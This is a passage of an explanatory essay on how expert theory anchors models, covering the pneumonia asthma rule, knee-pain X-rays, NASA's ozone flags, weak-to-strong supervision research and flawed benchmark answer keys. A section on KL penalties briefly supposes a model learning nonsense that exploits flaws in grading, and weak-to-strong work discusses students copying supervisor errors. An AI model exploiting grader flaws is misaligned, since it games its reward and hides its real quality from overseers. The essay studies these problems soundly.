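A model can also describe its data correctly and still be dangerous to follow. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's programs learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

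*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes how the team took this rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals had usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia at once, often to intensive care. According to Caruana and colleagues, that care worked so well that these patients died less often than average.

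Suppose 15% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care, compared with 11% of other patients, but asthma patients get intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 8%. The hospital's records then show death rates of 8% for asthma patients and 11% for the others. A model that learns those rates accurately will rank asthma patients as safer to send home, where they would lose the care that kept their death rate down.

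The model predicted deaths under the care that patients usually received, while the doctors were thinking about the risk without special care. Caruana (2022) makes this point about a later pneumonia model in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. He considers the model good for a health insurer but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. Statisticians would usually call the intensive care a mediator rather than a confounder, because asthma leads to the care and the care affects the outcome. The practical problem is the same either way, because the model's inputs don't include the care.

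Testing on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the danger, since they would have received the same care. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern and decided against using them on patients. It knew ways to correct for asthma, but it couldn't read the networks to find similar patterns. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care.

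Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from the same project. The model uses a separate graph to score each feature, such as age, and a few pairs of features, then adds up the scores. It learned the asthma pattern again, along with lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but would investigate before editing those graphs. The graph for heart rate looked odd because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero.

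A doctor can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Redrawing it is a form of anchoring, because the size of the increase comes from the doctor, not the data. Redrawing is reasonable here because doctors have separate grounds for thinking asthma dangerous. But if doctors redrew every graph that surprised them, they would also erase the patterns that contradicted their mistaken beliefs.

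To confirm the explanation, researchers would need to know what care each patient received and to have enough asthma patients who received ordinary care. Even then, the comparison could mislead if doctors had given ordinary care to the patients who seemed less ill. Assigning care at random would settle the question, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this is usually unethical.

### Training on pain instead of the expert's grade

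In the pneumonia project, the doctors could explain a pattern that the model had misrepresented, but in research on knee pain, the expert measure itself was incomplete. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients, and the grade explains little of the difference. Earlier research had therefore pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

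An American team tested that conclusion by training a neural network to predict from X-rays how much pain each patient reported. A network trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would probably have missed whatever the grades miss. The team trained its network on 25,049 X-rays of 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients.

On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the Kellgren–Lawrence grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction instead reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

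The network's predictions tracked pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, so it can't have relied only on recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and using that to predict pain. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. When the team left Black patients out of training, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of X-rays.

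This is good evidence that X-rays contain signs of pain that the grade omits, but it doesn't show that the grade is a poor measure of the features it was designed to record. More than half of the gap remained, so causes outside the knee may matter too. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the team couldn't tell which features of the knee it had used. If radiologists could identify those features, they could look for them in other patients, and a clinical trial could test whether treating them relieves pain.

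### The ozone readings that the software flagged

NASA's software flagged low ozone readings over Antarctica as doubtful but kept them. According to a popular story, the software discarded the readings as errors, and so NASA missed the ozone hole. British scientists then published their own measurements in May 1985, and NASA found the hole in its old data. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to trace this story and received a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters blamed the story on a colleague who hadn't been directly involved in processing the data and had given a wrong answer on a television programme.

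The flags on low ozone readings came from expert theory. A satellite measures ultraviolet light, and software has to work out how much ozone would produce that measurement. NASA's software used 21 standard ozone profiles, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018, *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*). A hundred units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick. The software couldn't reliably process values far outside that range, and it flagged any total below 180. This cutoff seemed reasonable because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983, and scientists expected industrial chemicals to reduce total ozone by only about 1% per decade.

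In the summer of 1984, NASA's team processed the data from October 1983 and noticed a jump in the number of flags. The team first suspected the instrument, so it compared the readings with those from the South Pole, the only ground station whose data it had. The station reported about 300 units where the satellite gave less than 180. But the station's staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths, and its scientists later withdrew the readings. The British station at Halley had correct low readings but didn't send its data to the shared archive. In October 1984, new measurements from the South Pole agreed with the satellite. That December, NASA's team submitted a summary of its results to a conference to be held the following August.

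NASA's scientists have a stake in this version of events, and Joe Farman, the lead author of the British paper, was more critical of them. In an oral history quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's article *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), Farman said that NASA was flagging something like 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking at it. But he also said that NASA knew about the low values by around January 1985, months before his own paper appeared, which also contradicts the popular story.

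Schmidt, a climate scientist, calls the popular story "mostly true, but not quite" and blames poor communication more than trust in algorithms. Letters from the time support him. In October 1983, one of Farman's colleagues wrote to ask NASA whether satellites could confirm readings of around 200 units. The letter went to a centre that didn't manage the satellite instruments, and NASA didn't process the relevant data until the following June.

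The software's assumptions made correct readings look doubtful, but the flags also led NASA's team to investigate them. If the software had replaced every low value with the nearest acceptable one, the team would have seen no jump in flags, and the map would have shown ozone that was low but not unprecedented. Confirming the readings didn't establish what caused the ozone loss, and some scientists attributed it to air movements or the solar cycle until an airborne expedition in 1987 found definitive evidence that chlorine was responsible.

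### A disagreement settled by proof

A proof can settle a disagreement without new measurements. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives a proof, produced by an AI model, that refutes two assumptions on which computer scientists had built a large body of work. This was not a case of anchored training, because nobody was fitting a model to data under these assumptions.

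The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis is that no method can get the exponent below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network, and the corresponding hypothesis is that its exponent can't go below 3. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended it, and their paper proves exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths.

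Experts had good reasons for their belief. Decades of work had produced only very small speed-ups, none of which lowered the exponents. Researchers had also linked the two problems to many others through reductions, which turn a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another. Nobody could speed up any of these problems, so each failure seemed to be further evidence that the others were hard too. But the failures weren't independent evidence, because a single new idea was enough to speed up many of the problems at once.

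Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Claude's algorithm uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Earlier proofs had also shown that certain restricted kinds of algorithm couldn't do better than the textbook methods. Those proofs still hold, but they don't cover the new algorithm.

This disagreement was about whether the algorithm solves every case within the stated time. It was easier to settle than the others because it involved no measurements and no patients whose care might distort the results. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

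It still matters which belief was wrong. A programmer who expects 3SUM to take about *n*² steps in practice is still right, because lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces *n*² by only about 1% for a list of a million numbers, and the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead outweighs this reduction. Some related questions also remain open. Experts had argued that finding three points on a line among *n* points must take about *n*² steps, because a faster method would also speed up 3SUM. That argument no longer holds, but nobody has used the new algorithm to solve the problem faster.

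### What exposed the conflicts and what settled them

In the cases that involved data, someone had kept a result that hadn't been changed to fit the disputed theory. Frame and colleagues had a network that didn't have to conserve water, the pneumonia team had a rule that doctors could read, the knee researchers had patients' own reports of pain, and NASA had the flagged readings. Accuracy scores alone would have been a poor guide, since in the pneumonia project they favoured the neural networks that the team considered too dangerous to use.

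Settling these conflicts required information from outside the disputed model and its training data, such as a second rainfall record or the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. Such information can also be wrong, as NASA found when it trusted the South Pole station, so it is safer to use two checks that can't both be affected by the same mistake.

The evidence settles some cases better than others. New measurements confirmed the low ozone readings, and the proof refuted the two hypotheses. For the 44 British catchments, faulty rainfall data are a likely explanation, but water crossing the catchment boundaries could have the same effect. The doctors' explanation of the asthma rule is convincing, but a direct test would mean withholding intensive care from patients who probably need it.

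## Does human supervision of AI systems have the same weakness?

Human judgement can anchor a general AI system much as an equation anchors a river model. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict huge amounts of human text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further on people's answers, comparisons and grades. If those people are wrong, the model can learn their mistakes, and those mistakes may not show up in its test scores, because people with the same beliefs often write the test answers.

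| Anchor | What training does | How an expert's error can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Teaches the model to reproduce people's answers | The model copies mistakes that follow a pattern |
| Grading rules and answer keys | Rewards answers that match | A correct answer that contradicts the key earns nothing |
| Penalty for departing from human behaviour | Keeps the model's output close to what people would write | A correct but unusual answer stays rare |
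| Theory absorbed from human text | Makes the model expect what textbooks state | The model may never look for contrary evidence |

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Studying how people supervise a system more capable than they are is hard because they can't reliably tell when the system is right. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) got around this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small model as the supervisor instead of a person.

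1. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and used it to label new examples.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. They call its score the strong ceiling.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

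$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

In one test, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A student built on a newer vision network reached 64.2%, and its ceiling was 74.9%. It recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and its ceiling, a PGR of about 42%. A student built on a smaller network reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 58%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%. A high PGR can therefore mean that the student's ceiling was close to the supervisor's accuracy.

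The main experiments used language models up to GPT-4, which today's systems have long since surpassed. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap when their supervisors were the smallest models. Reward models, which predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, although their task is the closest to how developers train chatbots.

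### Which mistakes the student copies

Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of the examples. If the errors are random, a student with enough data can still learn the right answer to every kind of question, because about 80% of the labels for each kind are right. But if the supervisor always gets one kind of question wrong, the student never sees a correct label for it. Burns and colleagues found some support for this in early experiments, where students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

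Their students did copy some errors. Agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be repeating at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

Longer training could make the copying worse. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct answers. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels lost about 10 of those points, because a test against those labels can't detect the supervisor's errors.

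Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This encouraging result may not carry over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had not learned to imitate small models, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes.

### Letting the student keep its disagreements

To reduce copying, they changed the target that the student learns from:

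target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

The verdict is 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold and 0 if below. The weight α starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students, leaving the supervisor with a quarter of the weight.

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 chance of being true and the student gives it 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's 0.9 counts as 1, so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Ordinary training would have pulled the student down toward 0.3. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, using the mixed target instead raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

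The method works only if the student is usually right when it disagrees. If the supervisor correctly gives a true statement 0.7 and the student gives it only 0.4, the target is 0.175, and training makes the student more confident in its mistake. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it made results worse on some datasets. It also sets the threshold so that half of the verdicts are "true", which requires knowing roughly how many should be true.

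### What later work adds

Theorists have since tried to explain why students don't copy all of their supervisors' errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations: the student can represent more than its supervisor, its training is more heavily regularised, or its training stops before it has absorbed the errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses the effect of stopping early in simple networks. The student learns the simpler components of the supervisor's predictions, while its other components barely move from their starting values. Stopping early would therefore protect a student from errors in fine detail, but the student would still learn an error in a simple, general belief.

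Disagreement between student and supervisor is a sign of progress in some cases but not in others. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. But Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example in which the disagreement gives no information about who is right.

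Each input in their example is three coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, which count as +1 or −1. A supervisor predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can't use *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. The true value is either *u*/2 + *v* or exactly the opposite. The mean squared errors are:

| | Truth is *u*/2 + *v* | Truth is −*u*/2 − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student | 4.25 | 8.25 |

The student's predictions are the same in both cases, and so are the supervisor's, so the two disagree by the same amount. But the student is worse than its supervisor in one case and better in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases, so telling them apart requires some independently checked answers.

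Li and Cai also show that a developer doesn't need many checked answers. With k supervisors, the developer has to estimate at most k − 1 unknown quantities to decide how much to trust each one, however large the student is. The theory covers students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes a fully retrained language model.

Other recent methods try to choose better labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity which labels are correct, then trains the student only on those. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping just the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very bad. Any such filter can remove errors that show up in the supervisor's confidence or internal activity, but it will probably keep errors that look the same there as correct labels.

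*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the difference between a better and a worse small model and applies it to a large one. It avoids directly imitating a weaker model, on the grounds that this limits the large model to a lower level of performance and damages abilities it already has. The large model can instead learn what changed between the small models without adopting everything they learned. However, if the better small model has also learned an expert's mistake, the difference will include it.

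### Answer keys that contain mistakes

A developer can also reward a model for matching an answer key or satisfying an expert's grading rules. If 10% of a key is wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90%, while one that has learned the writers' mistakes could score 100%. Similarly, a grading rule based on Noordewier's original promoter theory would have penalized any answer that left out conformation, the requirement he later gave up.

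Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, shows how such errors can collect in a test. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 experts wrote its 2,500 public questions. The organisers sent a question to reviewers with graduate degrees only if leading language models had failed it. They offered prizes of up to $5,000 for the best questions.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% were incorrect or misleading. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted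 questions.

The requirement that models fail each question probably made the problem worse. A question with a wrong answer key passes easily, because a model that answers it correctly appears to have failed. The organisers logged about 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. If every question with a wrong key passed, an error rate of 5.4% among the attempts would be enough to give 29% of the questions that passed a wrong key, before any expert review.

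FutureHouse's audit also has an anchor, the published literature. HLE accepted questions based on unpublished research, so an answer could contradict the literature and still be right.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions. Experts checked each question, its answer and its worked solution separately, and several language models attempted the question eight times. The team treated widespread failure by the models as a reason to recheck a question, but didn't accept agreement among them as proof. Two groups of experts then independently repaired the flawed questions, with suggestions from models, and other experts chose the final version.

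They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions include fixes to formatting and worked solutions, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. One question asked how often a language model would accept text drafted by an identical copy of itself, under a rule that compares the probabilities the two assign to the text. The listed answer was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny rounding differences between computer operations. In theory the probabilities are equal and the answer is exactly 100%, so a model that reasoned correctly got no credit.

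The accuracy of GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, rose from 14% to 52% on questions where the problem or answer needed revision. The other models showed similar gains. The method may account for part of the rise, because disagreement with the models helped select questions for repair and models helped suggest the repairs.

The corrected scores also show that siding with the models whenever they contradict an expert would be risky. The original versions of these questions were known to be flawed, but every model still got roughly half or more of the corrected versions wrong. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Correcting the questions cut GPT-5.2's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 63 points to 28. The faulty questions had therefore made it look more overconfident than it was, but much of the error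 remained.

Scale AI, which built HLE with the Center for AI Safety, had offered a bounty for reports of serious errors. Publishing an answer key lets outsiders find and report such errors. They can't check a private key that a company uses to train a model.

### A penalty for departing from human behaviour

When developers train a language model to earn a high reward, they often add a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, known as the reference model. It learned from human text and examples, so it stands in for human behaviour. Training then maximises

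average reward − λ × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and λ is the anchor strength. The best solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(reward/λ)

This resembles a Bayesian update, with human behaviour as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the reference model nearly always gives a textbook answer that is wrong. It gives the right answer one time in a thousand, and nonsense that exploits a flaw in the grading one time in a million. Either earns one more point of reward than the textbook answer. The table shows how common each would become if the textbook answer were the only alternative.

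| Answer | Reference model | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right but unusual | 0.1% | 96% | 13% |
| Exploits the grading | 0.0001% | 2% | 0.015% |

Under the weaker penalty, the right answer prevails and nonsense is fairly rare. The stronger penalty nearly eliminates nonsense but also leaves the textbook answer in place most of the time. Reducing nonsense is a good reason to have the penalty, since graders make mistakes and models tend to learn to exploit them in training. Burns and colleagues left open whether a student used as a reward model would remain reliable when another model was trained to maximise its scores.

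However, the penalty distinguishes the discovery from the exploit only by how likely each was under the reference model. If the discovery also had a one-in-a-million probability, the penalty would suppress it as much as the exploit. And if the grader shares the textbook's mistake, the right answer earns no extra reward, so lowering λ won't help.

### Can a model give up a law it learned from text?

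A language model can also learn an expert theory without anyone deliberately training it to, because the theory appears throughout its training text. Researchers test for this by putting models in simulated worlds with altered laws of physics.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes one such test, NewtonBench, created by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues. Its 324 tasks cover 12 areas of physics, each with three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of system complexity. One score records whether the model found an equation of the right form, ignoring the constants, and another measures how well its equation predicts new cases.

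As with O'Hagan's machine, adjusting a constant can hide a wrong law. Suppose gravity in the simulated world falls off as 1/*r*^1.5, but the model assumes the familiar 1/*r*² and adjusts only the constant. If it experiments only at distances between 1 and 1.2, its predictions can all be within 5% of the true force, an error that noise could easily hide. At a distance of 4, it would predict about half the true force. The absorbed theory can do harm before any fitting starts, because a model that assigns the law high confidence is less likely to test distant points.

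*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that earlier interactive tests typically kept the standard laws of physics and changed their parameters. It uses stranger force laws instead. The model has to choose where to place test particles and revise its ideas as it observes their noisy paths.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) adds a control scene, a room with ordinary physics, three balls and a grey tile that does nothing. Each of the other scenes changes one law. A model that always reported a new law would be right that something had changed in those scenes, but it would fail the control.

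These tests measure something narrower than the ability to correct experts. The altered laws are false in the real world, so a model that is slow to abandon the real ones may be behaving sensibly. Being asked to discover a world's laws also gives a model a reason to expect surprises, and helping with routine laboratory work wouldn't.

A model can sometimes overcome beliefs it has absorbed, as Claude did with the 3SUM hypothesis. But a proof settled that question, and most disputed beliefs can't be settled that way.

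### Scoring hypotheses by human plausibility

Most of these anchors pull a model toward human beliefs as a side effect. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed doing this deliberately in a scheme called "learning the prior", or imitative generalisation. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version.

People can train a model only on questions whose answers they can judge. On harder questions, the model might say what a person would say even if it has learned something better. Christiano therefore proposes giving people what the model has learned from the data, so that they can answer the harder questions themselves.

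Barnes's example is a collection of labelled dog photographs in which every husky happens to be on snow. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and then fail on huskies photographed on grass. Imitative generalisation searches for written instructions, *z*, that maximise

$$\log P_{\text{human}}(z)+\sum_i \log P_{\text{human}}(y_i\mid x_i,z)$$

The first term is how plausible people find the instructions, and the second is how well people could predict each label *y* from its photograph *x* if they assumed the instructions were true. Models learn to imitate both judgements, because people could not judge every candidate. People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photographs, and a final model learns from those labels.

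The rules "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky has white pixels below it" fit the original photographs equally well, so the choice between them depends on the first term, and people choose the sensible rule. Here the human anchor prevents an error that can't be detected from the data.

The same term works against a truth that people find absurd. Suppose two breeds differ only by a tiny mark on the ear, and people think this a million times less plausible than a rule about coat colour. If each photograph favours the true rule by a factor of two, it takes 20 photographs to overcome their doubt. If each favours it by only 1%, it takes about 1,400. If the photographs don't distinguish the rules, people will still favour the false one however many they see, and if they give the true rule a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it.

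The prior is still better than a penalty that grows with the dataset, because it counts only once while the evidence accumulates. People can also limit the damage by assigning some probability to ideas they find strange. Since the prior and the fit to the data are separate terms, a developer could look for instructions that fit the data unusually well but people find implausible.

Barnes considers this a research proposal with serious open questions. Text may be a hopeless way to convey some knowledge, such as how proteins fold. An alternative is to give people a neural network with notes on what each part detects, but the notes could be wrong. The label "husky detector" on a part that actually detects snow would fit the original photographs just as well as the correct label. People would have to notice from the network's structure that the label made no sense.

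### Where the comparison with scientific models breaks down

A hydrologist can check a theory against a river gauge. Whether human supervision can be checked in a similar way depends on the question. If a developer wants to know which of two replies a user prefers, the user's judgement is the measurement, and no expert could show it to be wrong. If a model answers a chemistry question or writes a short program, an experiment or a test can check the result. But Burns and colleagues imagine a future system that writes a million lines of complicated code, and ask how people could judge whether it is safe to run. In that case, there may be no independent evidence to compare with the human grade.

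Calculating the performance gap recovered requires correct answers, both to score all three models and to train the one that sets the ceiling, so nobody could calculate it for questions that people can't answer.

An unanchored comparison model is also hard to build. The LSTMs that outperformed the bucket models had learned only from weather and river records, but a language model trained without human grading has still learned from human text, so it may share the graders' beliefs. For the same reason, agreement among several language models is weaker evidence than agreement among separate instruments.

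Human supervisors have one advantage over an equation, which stays wrong until somebody edits it. They can explain their judgements and change their minds, as Noordewier did. A human anchor can therefore improve during training if someone shows the experts the cases where the model's output differs from their judgements.

Another response is to train a model only on questions that people can answer reliably and hope it learns to handle harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess, using correct moves from easy puzzles. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. The team could tell only because each puzzle has a known best move.

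## How can training and review keep informative disagreements visible?

Most disputed theories can't be checked against known correct answers, so a team has to look for conflicts in the data it already has. Several methods make these conflicts easier to see. Some need only extra training runs, while others change how a model combines theory with data. None of them can establish which side is right, so a team also needs a routine for reviewing what it finds.

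### Train a second model without the theory

The simplest method is to train an unanchored comparison model, then map where its predictions differ from the anchored model's. Training each model several times from different random starts helps, because a difference between the models is weak evidence of anchoring's effect if runs of the same model differ by as much.

In the river example, the anchored slope of 0.96 seemed to support the theory's value of 1.0. The comparison model gives a slope of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.05, which is four standard errors below the theory's value. The map would show the largest differences in the wettest weeks.

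Smaller errors take much more data to find. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so detecting a gap of 0.1 as confidently as one of 0.2 takes four times as much data, or nearly eight years of weekly records instead of two. Dividing the data to locate errors more precisely also makes each estimate less reliable. If the hydrologist fits each season separately, each standard error doubles to about 0.10, and a gap of 0.2 is then only two standard errors.

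*Physically Misinformed Neural Networks* (Colchamiro, 2025) turns the comparison into a formal test for PINNs. It uses conformal prediction, which turns errors on held-out data into ranges for future errors, to judge whether adding an equation is likely to improve a network's fit. The test worked as intended on simulated heat flow. Applied to share options, it favoured the Black–Scholes equation, a standard pricing formula that assumes a share's volatility is constant. Volatility varies in real markets, so passing the test is a reason to use an equation but doesn't show that its assumptions are true.

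A comparison model learns from the same records as the anchored one, so it can't reveal a faulty gauge or a confounded pattern. It may also predict no better than a hybrid whose learned part has overridden the theory. In that case, the entropy of the network's internal values may be more informative than its accuracy.

Weather forecasters can get a similar map from a single model. In the "weak constraint" method that Wikle and colleagues describe, each step of the forecast is

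next state = theory(current state) + η

where η is the theory's error at that step. The fitted values of η show where and when the model had to depart from the theory. But forecasters have to supply the typical size of η beforehand or estimate it separately. If they set it too low, the penalty on η hides the theory's error just as a large λ does.

### Vary the anchor strength

A modeller can also train models at several values of λ and plot each one's misfit to the data. Misfit here is the increase in squared error over the unanchored model, divided by the noise variance.

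| λ | Estimate | Misfit statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 4.0 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 10.2 |
| 1600 | 0.988 | 14.2 |

If *w* is the theory's share of the estimate, λ/(S + λ), the misfit equals 16*w*². As λ grows, the misfit approaches 16, the square of the four standard errors between theory and data. If the unanchored estimate had been 0.95, the curve would have had exactly the same shape but a ceiling of 1. Every such curve bends at about the same place, so a bend is no evidence against the theory. The height of the ceiling is what matters, because chance would push it above 3.8 only about one time in twenty if the theory were right.

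Separate curves for ordinary days and floods would help locate the fault. The main drawback is the computation required, because a neural network needs retraining at every λ, and several times at each to average out random variation between runs. Five values of λ with five runs each means training 25 networks.

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to make small changes in a Bayesian model's anchor strength without refitting. The method raises the prior to a power α close to 1, which for a normal prior is the same as multiplying λ by α. A fitted Bayesian model usually comes as thousands of sampled parameter values, so the method only has to reweight each sample by its prior probability raised to the power α − 1. It then does the same with the likelihood of the data and compares the two effects.

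In the river example with λ = 400, doubling the prior's weight raises the estimate from 0.96 to 0.978, a shift of 0.8 posterior standard deviations. Doubling the data's weight instead lowers it to 0.933, a shift of 1.2 standard deviations. Both changes would trigger Kallioinen and colleagues' alarm threshold, which corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. They treat sensitivity to both the prior and the data as a sign that the two conflict.

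They tried this on a model that predicts body fat from thirteen measurements. They had given every coefficient the same prior, and the fitted values all looked reasonable. The check flagged only wrist circumference. Wrists vary much less in size than waists do, so the wrist coefficient needed a wider prior, and the shared one had pulled it toward zero. When they scaled the priors to each measurement, the coefficient moved from −1.45 to −1.86.

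A very strong anchor can make this check give the wrong result. With λ = 40,000 in the river example, doubling the data's weight moves the estimate by only a fifth of a standard deviation. The program would then report that the data are weak, not that they conflict with the theory, even though they are as far from the theory as before. In Kallioinen and colleagues' simulations, sensitivity to the data also began to fall once the prior started to dominate.

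### Make the theory's influence adjustable after training

Retraining at each λ is unnecessary if the network learns to work at any anchor strength. Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, built such a network, called DeepCTRL. One part of it encodes the input for predicting the data and another encodes it for following a rule. A dial, α, sets how much each part contributes to the output. At every training step the program picks a random α between 0 and 1 and minimises

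α × rule loss + (1 − α) × data loss

after rescaling the two losses so that neither dominates. Most of the random values fall near 0 or 1, which trains the extremes thoroughly. The user can then turn the dial at any time.

One test used weekly shop sales and the rule that a higher price means lower sales. To teach the rule, the program raised an item's price slightly and penalised the network if its predicted sales went up. Seo and colleagues grouped items by how strongly price and sales had moved in opposite directions, and found that the α giving the best predictions was higher for groups with a stronger relationship. They also took a network trained on items that fitted the rule and applied it to items whose prices and sales had tended to rise together. The best α for those items was zero.

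If the best α is zero, the rule doesn't help predict those sales, but it could still be right about the effect of raising prices. A shop may charge more when demand is high, so prices and sales rise together even though each increase puts some customers off.

Another test used 70,000 patient records and the rule that higher blood pressure means a higher risk of heart disease. The best α was close to 1 for a group in which most patients fitted the rule, and about 0.5 for a group in which fewer did. Seo and colleagues built these groups from patients' known diagnoses, so the test shows that the best α responds to a failure of the rule that someone already knows about.

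Setting α to zero in DeepCTRL doesn't produce an unanchored model. On a simulated double pendulum, where the rule was that friction can't add energy, DeepCTRL with α at zero was still more accurate than a network trained without the rule. Training with the rule had changed parts of the network that both encoders share. This helps prediction, but a modeller still needs a separate model trained without the rule for comparison. The best α is also imprecise, at 0.2 on the pendulum validation data and 0.4 on the test data.

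### Test for conflict before combining theory and data

The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that checking a model and estimating its parameters are different tasks. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, repeats the argument and points out that the posterior can't show whether the model is adequate. His check uses the theory and its stated uncertainty to calculate, before any data arrive, how likely each possible dataset is. If the real data are among the least likely, something in the model is wrong.

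That something could be the prior or the rest of the model. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, check the two separately. An analyst first checks whether any parameter value could plausibly have produced the data. In the river example, that means checking whether flow rises in a straight line with surplus. If it doesn't, asking whether the expert has the right slope is pointless. If it does, the analyst checks the prior using only the data summary that bears on the parameter.

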